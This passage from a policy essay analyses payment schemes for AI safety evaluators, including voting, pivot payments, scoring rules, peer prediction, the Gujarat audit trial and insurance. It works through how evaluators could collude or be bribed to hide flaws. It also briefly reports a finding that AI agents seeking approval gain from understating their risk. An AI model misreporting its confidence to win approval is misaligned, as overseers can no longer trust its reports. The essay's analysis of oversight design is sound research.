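Bierbrauer and Hellwig considered only coalitions that no smaller group of members would want to break up, and they didn't let members pay one another. Only voting resists even these fairly weak coalitions. Their *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for very large populations, where a coalition must expect to gain regardless of what its members believe. Guo and Yannelis's *Robust coalitional implementation* (2022) also finds that a designer who knows neither the coalitions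 nor the participants' beliefs can achieve only a narrow range of decision rules.

### What a vote loses

Unlike the pivot payment, a vote requires no deposits, leaves no surplus to dispose of, and doesn't charge evaluators for objecting. Voting for the decision one prefers is still a dominant strategy. But a stake of −50 counts the same as a stake of −5, so a vote sometimes produces the wrong decision.

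| Stakes | Total | Majority vote | One objection blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50, +20, +10 | −20 | Release | Delay |
| −5, +20, +10 | +25 | Release | Delay |
| −10, −10, +50 | +30 | Delay | Delay |

In the running example, a majority vote releases the model and leaves the three evaluators 20 worse off. The vote gives B and C what they could otherwise have got by colluding. A rule that lets one objection block the release protects A, but it also gives a veto to an evaluator that would lose only 5, or to one that a competitor has paid to object.

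Bierbrauer and Hellwig's theorem allows any threshold between these extremes, and they note that the best one depends on how strongly each side is likely to feel. Suppose the body expects a typical objector to lose 50 from a release and a typical supporter to gain 15. On a panel of five, four supporters would gain 60 in total, more than the one objector would lose, so four votes should be enough. On a panel of three, two supporters would gain only 30, so the body should require all three votes. These thresholds are right on average, but they can give the wrong decision when the actual stakes are unusual.

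A flat charge can also change the decision. If every evaluator had to pay 15 after a release, C would vote against it, since a release is worth only 10 to C. The body would then delay, as it should, and nobody would pay. But if A's stake were −5, the same charge would block a release worth a total of 25 to the three evaluators.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig illustrate the loss with ten people and a project that costs 4 per person. Three people value it at 10 each and seven at 3 each, so the total value is 51 and the cost is 40. The pivot rule would build it and charge everyone 4, leaving each of the seven worse off by 1. None of them can stop the project alone, but together they can stop it by claiming to value it at zero. The right decision therefore relies on honest information from people whom it harms. In a majority vote, the seven would vote the project down, and the group would forgo a net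 gain of 11.

The ban on side payments also matters because without it members could buy votes. Suppose release is worth −30 to A, +50 to B and +5 to C, so a majority rightly favours it. A could pay C 10 to vote against it. A would then lose 10 instead of 30, C would gain 10 instead of 5, and B would lose a release worth 50 unless it heard about the deal and outbid A. Bierbrauer and Hellwig think voting rules would probably stop being coalition-proof if members could pay one another, although no other kind of rule would take their place.

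The cost of a bribe depends on the threshold. In the running example, the developer gets its release without paying a bribe under a majority vote. Under the pivot payment, it has to promise one evaluator just over 20. If a single objection blocks the release, it has to offer A more than 50. A competitor that wants a delay would find the veto much cheaper to exploit, since it could buy C's objection for a little over 10.

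With more than two options, people can vote in steps. Bierbrauer and Hellwig show that, for an important class of rules, it is enough to count, at each level of a public project, how many people favour going one level higher. An AI panel could vote first on release to a few vetted customers and then on general release, with a higher threshold for the second vote. Evaluators could then express a little more than yes or no, but still not how much they stand to lose.

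### Asking colluders to identify themselves

Another option is to let evaluators report their coalitions as well as their stakes. In *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness*, Chen and Micali (2012) design an auction for a single good in which bidders report both what the good is worth to them and which coalition they belong to. Reporting both truthfully is a dominant strategy for every coalition, even if its members can pay each other and coordinate perfectly. Disclosing a coalition benefits its members because their bids no longer raise the price when one of them wins.

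This gets around the usual impossibility theorems, which assume that participants report only values. But according to *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, Chen and Micali assume that the auctioneer knows the highest value any bidder might have and can impose large fines. The same paper removes both assumptions for auctions of several identical goods, but proves that no such mechanism exists for auctions in which bidders may want any combination of different goods.

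It isn't clear what would reward evaluators for admitting that they are partners. In an auction, a partner's bid can raise the price a bidder pays, so admitting the partnership saves money. Under the pivot payment, B and C would lose money by admitting theirs, because B's support for release lowers C's charge.

### What colluders don't know about each other

Colluding evaluators, like the body, may not know one another's stakes. Suppose B gains 20 from a release, while C loses either 2 or 18, each equally likely. B wants to pay C to join it in claiming +60. To be sure of C's help, B would have to offer at least 18 and would keep at most 2. If B offers 3, C accepts only half the time, but B then keeps 17. B does better on average with the low offer, so its ignorance of C's loss prevents half of the deals that would have benefited them both.

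Jacques Crémer asked in 1996 whether this kind of ignorance could protect Groves payments from collusion. Safronov (2018), in *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation*, summarises the answer as mostly no: it is generally impossible to make honesty a dominant strategy for coalitions, so a planner needs to know how likely the various stakes are.

Evaluators who want the same decision can collude without knowing the size of each other's stakes. Suppose the body accepts reports between −100 and +100, and B and C each tell a go-between whether they want a release. If both say yes, both report +100. Otherwise they report honestly. Whenever both want a release, they get one without paying. Neither has a reason to mislead the go-between, because saying yes falsely could only bring about a release it doesn't want. Not knowing the size of each other's stakes does hinder deals in which one colluder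 has to be paid.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (1998) models deals of the second sort. A government asks two people whether the value they place on a public good is high or low. A third party then offers them a secret contract that specifies what each should report and what one should pay the other. Because the third party doesn't know their values, the contract has to give both people a reason to reveal them truthfully, and both must be willing to sign.

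Their earlier paper, from 1997, found that when the two values are unrelated, the government can do as well as if collusion were impossible, as long as it may treat the two people differently. The colluders need honest information from each other, and getting it uses up what they would have gained. When the values are correlated, preventing collusion has a cost. If the correlation is weak, the government faces much the same constraints as if the colluders knew each other's values. If it is almost perfect, the government can nearly reach the ideal outcome by providing nothing when the two reports differ. This breaks up the collusion, and honest reports rarely differ, so the government rarely has to do it.

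That last remedy suits AI evaluation poorly. A body that delayed every release on which two evaluators disagreed would give each of them a veto. The remedy causes few delays only if honest disagreement is rare, and one purpose of having several evaluators is to find out when they disagree.

### Making the coalition bear the consequences

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, extended this work to any number of participants. Their central step is to fix the organiser's payoff, so that a coalition of all the participants keeps every gain and bears every loss from its choices. They describe this as "selling the firm" to the coalition.

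Their example is a buyer choosing between two suppliers. Suppose each supplier's cost is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $300,000. In an ordinary auction, the supplier with the lower bid does the job and the buyer pays the higher bid, which averages $200,000. If the suppliers collude, one of them bids $300,000 and the buyer pays that amount.

In Che and Kim's version, the buyer always pays 200 to the losing supplier, which then pays the winner the winner's own bid. In equilibrium, each supplier bids 150 plus a third of its cost. If their costs are 90 and 180, they bid 180 and 210. The second supplier receives 200 from the buyer, pays 180 to the first and keeps 20. The first does the job for 90 and keeps the other 90. Together they have 110, which is the fixed 200 minus the lower cost. No agreement between them can increase that sum, because the cheaper supplier is already doing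 the job.

Each supplier's bid is best only on average, given what it expects of the other, so the bids form an equilibrium but are not dominant strategies. The organiser has to know how likely the various costs are. The theory also applies only if collusion begins after the suppliers have agreed to take part, so it does not cover evaluators who together threaten to boycott a panel. With so few evaluators available, a boycott could be effective.

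Che and Kim also cover coalitions of only some participants. If the organiser can identify any two members, it can make those two bear the consequences, which protects it against every coalition that contains both. This takes less knowledge than merging a group, which requires a complete list of members. But the result assumes that participants' private information is uncorrelated, and it works only for outcomes that keep outsiders honest and willing to take part whatever the others' information turns out to be. It also offers no protection if the organiser suspects B and C when A and B are colluding.

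The idea is even harder to apply to the public's interest in a release. Che and Kim's buyer knows what the job is worth to it regardless of what the suppliers know, but the public doesn't know what a release is worth to it because that depends on what the evaluators have found. Even if the body knew the release's value to the public, the panel would have to bear the public's entire loss. If a release would do $30 million of harm, the evaluators would have to receive $30 million less in total after a release than after a delay.

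### Compensating each evaluator separately

If the body considers only the evaluators' own stakes, it just needs payments that balance. Payments already balance in the scheme that charges for average harm, but a smaller coalition can still exploit it. Safronov attributes this weakness to how the scheme divides compensation. If B's report affects A but not C, C still has to pay part of the compensation.

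In Safronov's scheme, evaluators pay each other directly. They all report at once, but the body processes the reports in a fixed order. After each report, it recalculates what everyone can expect from the final decision. Each of the other evaluators then pays the evaluator who submitted the report the amount by which it raised their expected result, or receives from that evaluator the amount by which it lowered it.

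Suppose A's stake is −50 or −10, B's is +20 or +60, and C's is +10 or +50. Each party's two values are equally likely, and the stakes are independent. The body should release the model unless all three stakes take their lower value. It processes B's report first, then C's, then A's. Before any reports, A expects to lose 23.75. If B reports +20, a delay becomes more likely and A's expected loss falls to 17.5, so A pays B 6.25. If C then reports +10, A's expected loss falls to 5, so A pays C 12.5. If B had reported +60, release would have been certain and A's expected loss would have risen to 30, so B would have paid A 6.25.

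Suppose B's and C's true stakes are +20 and +10, and they consider claiming +60 and +50. The table shows their combined results, averaged over A's two possible stakes. Payments between B and C cancel out.

| Reports of B and C | Gain from the decision | Net payment from A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 and +10 (honest) | 15 | 18.75 | 33.75 |
| +60 and +50 | 30 | −6.25 | 23.75 |

The lie costs B and C 10, the same amount it costs the three evaluators as a group. A's average loss is 23.75 whether B and C lie or not, because they have to compensate A for any change in its prospects. Since the payments balance, B and C must bear the whole loss. The argument works for coalitions of any size, even if the members know one another's stakes and can pay each other. Safronov also proves that every equilibrium leads to the right decision, so the scheme avoids the bad equilibria that the pivot payment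 allows.

But the guarantee to A is only an average over the stakes A might have had. If A's stake is −50 and everyone is honest, A pays B and C a total of 33.75 for the delay, a little more than the pivot charge of 30. If B and C lie, A ends up 43.75 worse off. A would have gained from the same lie if its stake had been −10. That gain offsets the loss in the average, but A still bears the loss when its stake is −50 and it raises the alarm.

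Honesty is again only an equilibrium, and a coalition that knows enough about outsiders can profit by lying. Suppose B's and C's true stakes are +60 and +50 and they have learned that A's is −10. If they report honestly, they gain 110 from the release and pay A 6.25, which leaves them with 103.75. If they claim +20 and +10 instead, the body still releases the model. A first pays them 18.75 because their reports appear to make a delay more likely, and they pay back only 15 when A's report makes the release certain, which leaves them with 113.75. The lie is profitable if they are more than 87.5% sure that A's stake is −10.

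Safronov's proof requires independent private values and publicly known odds for each possible stake, and it assumes that nobody can quit. Independence is the hardest condition for evaluators to meet. If one developer does business with all three evaluators, a large stake for B makes a large stake for C more likely, and the compensation the body calculates will be wrong. Safronov says extending the scheme to correlated stakes is not straightforward.

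### Drawing the panel at random

Random selection doesn't require knowing the odds of each stake. In *Sampling Approach to the Free Rider Problem*, Green and Laffont (1978) proposed applying a Groves payment to a random sample of people and letting the sample decide for everyone. In their paper on coalitions, they argue that sampling also makes collusion costly and unlikely. Honesty remains a dominant strategy for each sampled person acting alone, because the payment rule hasn't changed.

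Sampling works well in a large city. If the body draws 1,000 people out of 100,000, the chance that it draws both members of a given pair is about one in 10,000. Anyone who wanted to build a reliable coalition would have to recruit hundreds of people, most of whom would never be asked to report.

The pool of AI evaluators is much smaller. If the body drew panels of three from the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, the chance of drawing both members of a given pair would be one in 22. If conflicts of interest ruled out half of the members, the chance would rise to one in five. With only the four assessors that OpenAI named in November, it would be one in two. Larger coalitions would have an advantage. If six of the twelve members were willing to cooperate, half of all panels would include at least two of them.

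Random selection also leaves out expertise. Each evaluator in a pool of twelve would miss three panels out of four, including the evaluator best able to recognise a biological danger. The body could divide the pool by speciality and draw one evaluator from each group, but some groups might then contain only one or two organisations.

Evaluators can also collude after the draw, without recruiting anyone in advance, if they find out who else is on the panel and phone them. To prevent this, the body would need to keep the names secret until everyone had reported, which is hard when evaluators work in the developer's offices for weeks and the developer approves their staff. It could ask for reports soon after the draw, but that would leave less time for a serious evaluation.

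Because of the ties between them, evaluators also know one another far better than these theories assume. They can often guess which of their colleagues would welcome a release. Confidential contract terms might make it harder for one evaluator to agree a price for another's false report, but two that both want a release can defeat the pivot payment without knowing anything more about each other.

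## Other ways to pay for findings, and how they stand up to collusion

Voting, random panels and the other repairs still collect evaluators' preferences. A body that wants their findings could pay for those instead. Several methods do this, and they differ in whether the payment depends on the finding, whether the truth must become known later, and what two evaluators can gain by coordinating their reports.

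### Scoring a forecast

An evaluator can express its finding as a forecast, such as a 30% chance that the model will cause a serious incident within six months of release. A scoring rule then sets the evaluator's pay according to what happens. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an incident counted as 1 and no incident as 0.

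Suppose the body pays A 100 (thousand dollars, as before) minus 100 times that square. If A believes the chance is 30% and says so, it loses 49 after an incident and 9 otherwise, so it expects to keep 79. If it says 10% or 50% instead, it expects to keep 75. A forecast that differs from A's real belief by x costs A 100x² on average, so A expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives an equivalent rule for any number of outcomes, under which the evaluator receives twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities.

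Unlike a pivot payment, this gives even an evaluator with no stake in the release a reason to report what it found. But the incentive is weak when the danger is rare. An evaluator that thinks the chance of disaster is one in a thousand loses ten cents on average by reporting zero.

The incentive to report truthfully is also weak compared with most stakes. Suppose the body delays the release if B's forecast is 25% or more, and B gains 20 from a release. Assume for now that the body can score B's forecast whether or not it delays the release. If B believes the chance is 30%, reporting just under 25% costs it 0.25 and brings it 20. B would tell this lie whenever its real estimate was between 25% and about 70%.

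*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents that must report their confidence to get permission to act. If approval depends on the reported confidence and the agent gains from approval, an ordinary scoring rule no longer makes honesty optimal. Under the paper's formula, B would understate the risk by 20/200, or 10 percentage points, if the chance of release fell steadily from 100% to zero as B's forecast rose.

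*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes cancelling an expert's stake with a compensating payment. Here the body would pay B 20 for a delay, but it would have to know B's stake. If the stake were really 25, B would still hide any risk below about 47%.

### A forecast that stops the release

A forecast that changes the decision may have no correct value. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases that leads a government to impose measures that prevent the rise. Similarly, suppose a release would carry a 30% risk, and a forecast of 30% would be enough to stop it. Any forecast high enough to stop the release is wrong, because the risk becomes zero. Any forecast low enough to allow it, such as 20%, is also wrong, because the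 risk is then 30%.

Boeken and colleagues first ask for a conditional forecast, the chance of an incident if the body releases the model. This has a correct value, but the body can check it only after a release, so it also has to decide what to pay A if it delays the release. If it then pays A nothing, A will understate the risk to be sure of earning a score, and if it pays the full 100, A will overstate the risk to avoid being scored.

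The right payment after a delay is 81.25, which is what an honest evaluator would expect to earn from a release with a 25% risk. If A has no stake, it then prefers a release when it believes the risk is lower than 25% and a delay when it believes the risk is higher. But A earns the same 81.25 whether it believes the risk is 30% or 90%, so it has no reason to report which. And if A is certain that the model is safe, a false alarm costs it only 18.75, so a competitor of the developer could bribe it to raise one for slightly more than that.

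Scoring causes a different problem when the body has several options with uncertain results. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which carries over to the quadratic rule. Suppose A believes that a limited release has a 50% chance of causing an incident and a full release has a 75% chance. If A is honest, the body chooses the limited release and A expects to keep 75. If A claims that the limited release has an 80% chance, the body chooses the full release and never tests the false claim. A forecasts the full release honestly and expects to keep 81.25. A has no stake in either option, but it earns more from the more dangerous one because the result is easier to predict.

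Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a body can restore the incentive to report honestly by giving every option some chance of being chosen and scaling up the scores for unlikely ones. For example, it could release a random one in twenty of the models it considered dangerous and multiply the scores for those models by 20. A safety body is very unlikely to agree to this.

Boeken and colleagues also build on the idea of paying a forecaster in proportion to how well the decision turns out for the body. Adding a suitably scaled scoring rule rewards accuracy too. The body would have to put a value on every possible outcome, including a catastrophe.

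Hudson solves this by making evaluators compete. With two evaluators, each receives its own score minus the other's. Steering the body towards a more predictable option raises both scores equally, so neither gains. The body acts on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, so one evaluator alone can't dissuade it from a good choice. Hudson designed the scheme for AI systems that all know the true probabilities and care only about their scores, and tested it in a toy environment.

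Human organisations with a stake in the outcome could exploit it easily. If A and B both believe the risk is 30% but B claims 5%, the body trusts B and releases the model. B expects to lose 6.25 to A, but gains 20 from the release. If A wants the release as well, both can claim 5%, and their scores then cancel out, so they lose nothing by lying.

Scoring each evaluator separately holds up better against collusion than the pivot rule does. Suppose A, B and C all believe the risk is 30%, and the body averages their forecasts and again scores them regardless of its decision. B has to report just under 15% to bring the average below 25% alone, which costs it 2.25. If B and C cooperate, each can report just under 22.5%, at a total cost of 1.13. Collusion therefore halves the cost of the lie, whereas under the pivot rule B and C could eliminate their charges.

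The body could avoid unchecked forecasts by asking about something it will observe even if it delays, such as whether a second team will get the model to carry out a simulated cyberattack within a month. The forecasts would then be checked against the second team's report rather than the truth about the model.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction pays evaluators according to how their reports compare with one another, so nobody has to find out which reports are true. Rewarding agreement alone can discourage truthful reports when flaws are hard to find. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh corrected for this in 2013 by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

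Suppose A and B both test the same ten safeguards and report whether each one holds or fails. The body picks one safeguard at random and pays both evaluators 1 if their reports on it match. It then compares A's report on a second safeguard with B's report on a third and deducts 1 from each evaluator if those reports match.

If each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing and each test is right 90% of the time, honest reports on the same safeguard match 82% of the time. Honest reports on different safeguards match 62% of the time, mostly because most safeguards hold. Each evaluator earns the difference, 0.20 on average. If both say everything holds, their reports always match in both comparisons and they earn nothing.

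The subtraction also helps with flaws that are hard to find. Suppose half of the safeguards are flawed, and each test catches a flaw 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If A has found a flaw, there is a 30% chance that B has reported it too, compared with 15% for a safeguard picked at random. On average, A earns 0.15 by reporting the flaw and loses 0.15 by denying it.

But A and B can earn much more by ignoring the evidence. They can agree to report that the five safeguards the developer cares about most all hold, which also pleases the developer, and that the other five all fail. Their reports on the same safeguard then always match, while their reports on different safeguards match only four times in nine. Each earns 0.56, nearly three times as much as by reporting honestly.

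Evaluators may be able to coordinate their reports without talking to each other. If both copy the developer's own account of its safeguards, their reports will match more often than they would by chance, even if neither runs a test. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown studied this kind of shortcut in 2016. In their model, checking some reports against a trusted source and paying a flat fee for the rest required fewer checks than a scheme that also used peer prediction.

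Peer prediction also pays nothing for a finding that only one evaluator can make. If B cannot detect a biological danger, B's report is no more likely to match A's when A has found one, so A earns the same on average whether it reports the danger or hides it.

### Random assignment and re-checks in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to submit an audit every year, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator.

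The old system already had rules against abuse. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

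The study covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half for the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

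Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

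Plants with the new auditors also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

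Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time.

According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL says software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor regulators can influence who audits a particular plant.

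### What would carry over to AI evaluation

A flat fee from a pooled fund would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Random assignment would be harder because AI evaluators are few and specialised, whereas the 42 audit firms that took part in the scheme's first year could all do much the same work. Drawing panels at random is difficult for the same reason.

Re-checks would work for some AI findings. A second team can test exactly the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the colleges in Gujarat used the same standard procedures as the auditors, and AI evaluators have no such procedures for many of the most serious risks. Repeating a reported test also wouldn't reveal a test that the evaluator chose to leave out, so the second team would need the freedom to choose some tests of its own.

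Access is the biggest difference between auditing plants in Gujarat and evaluating AI developers. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit and cut off its water and electricity. About one in ten plants in the study had lost a utility connection in the previous year. AI developers face nothing comparable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. It recommends standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if a developer could give an unwelcome evaluator a slower connection and fewer documents.

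Evaluators paid flat fees gain nothing from each other's reports, so they have much less reason to collude than under a pivot payment. The accuracy bonus was easier to exploit. It ranked auditors against one another, so they could all have agreed to be equally careless without changing their total pay.

Re-checks deter lying only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a falsely clean report is worth 40 more to an evaluator than an honest one because it brings future business. If the body re-checks 20% of reports and always recognises a false one, the penalty has to exceed 40 / 0.2 = 200. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) use this kind of calculation to set re-check rates, and assume that those being checked will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the body. Coordinating reports with other evaluators doesn't help a liar here, because its penalty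 depends only on its own report and re-check.

An evaluator does gain by colluding with the organisation that re-checks its work. Gujarat used colleges as re-checkers, and they never competed with the auditors for work at these plants. In AI, the only organisation able to repeat evaluator A's work might be evaluator B, and A might be re-checking B a month later. Each would then have a reason to confirm the other's results.

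### Taking back the fee for a missed danger

A government could also reward evaluators for catching unsafe behaviour. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, argue that this incentive is self-defeating. In their model, an auditor chooses whether to invest in good tests, and an AI company sees that choice before deciding how safely to behave. If the auditor invests, the company behaves safely, so the auditor catches nothing and earns no reward. The auditor then stops investing, and the company goes back to behaving unsafely.

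Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor and takes the money back only if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. The table shows what an auditor earns under each scheme if careful work costs 1, the payment is 1.2, and companies behave safely only when the auditor is careful.

| Scheme | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
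| Bounty for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| Fee taken back after a miss | +0.2 | 0 |

In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies, the bounty had almost no effect on safety, while the vigilant fee made careful auditing much more common. Mixing the two by paying even a fifth of the money as bounties eliminated this benefit.

The fee suits AI evaluation in one important way, because an evaluator keeps the fee when it reports a danger, whereas under the pivot rule A pays 30 for stopping the release. But the fee rewards an evaluator for having no known misses rather than for finding dangers. The model leaves out false alarms, and in practice an evaluator could protect its fee by objecting to every release.

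Bova and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Auditors may not want a business in which one missed flaw can cost them their income. If companies behave unsafely whatever the auditor does, even a careful auditor loses money at this fee, because it catches them only 60% of the time. The scheme also works less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a handful of companies develop frontier AI.

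The scheme works only if the government can sometimes discover the truth without relying on the evaluators, who could otherwise protect one another. Suppose evaluator A hides a flaw and will lose its fee of 100 if the flaw is found. The government has a 10% chance of discovering the flaw on its own, and there is a 40% chance that evaluator B will report it, so A expects to lose 46. If B agrees to keep quiet, A expects to lose only 10, and it can keep quiet in turn when B misses something. Bova and colleagues don't model collusion, though they argue that a large and varied group of auditors would be harder for a company to capture.

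### Making an insurer pay for a wrong assessment

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes having risk assessed by a company that loses money if its assessment is wrong. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would evaluate the models themselves or hire evaluators.

Suppose an insurer covers up to $500 million of damage and believes there is a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. It expects to pay out $10 million a year. If an evaluator hides a flaw that raises the chance to 6%, the insurer unknowingly takes on another $20 million a year in expected claims. If an evaluator invents a flaw, the insurer charges too much and may lose the customer to a rival. The insurer therefore has a reason to avoid both errors, while vigilant incentives punish only missed dangers.

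Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who would have to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests themselves, but Weil thinks that works because their customers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. Much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never chose to use it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likewise finds that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where the market provides little discipline, as with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

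Weil and Trout disagree about competition between insurers. Weil expects it to push them towards accurate prices. Trout points to cases where insurers charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. He would prefer one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks. Insurers have behaved both well and badly in the past, so the details of any mandate would matter a great deal.

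Insurers may be unwilling to take on this role. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still never developed a way to verify customers' security. Evaluators working inside the developers could provide some of the information insurers lack. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and charged more when they were uncertain.

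Weil's proposal is weakest for disasters too large for an insurer to cover. He accepts this, and would add public oversight, a duty to disclose risk assessments and liability for false ones. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes.

An insurer still has to get honest reports from the evaluators it hires, and a developer could bribe two of them to hide the same flaw. But here the insurer would bear the loss, and with $20 million a year at risk, it could easily afford a third evaluation. That protection disappears if the developer owns the insurer, because the developer then bears the loss itself and no independent company checks its work. Trout would therefore bar developers from meeting the requirement through insurers they own outright.

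Insurance also lets the developer decide whether to release. A bad finding raises the premium, but a developer that expects to earn billions from a release may pay it anyway.
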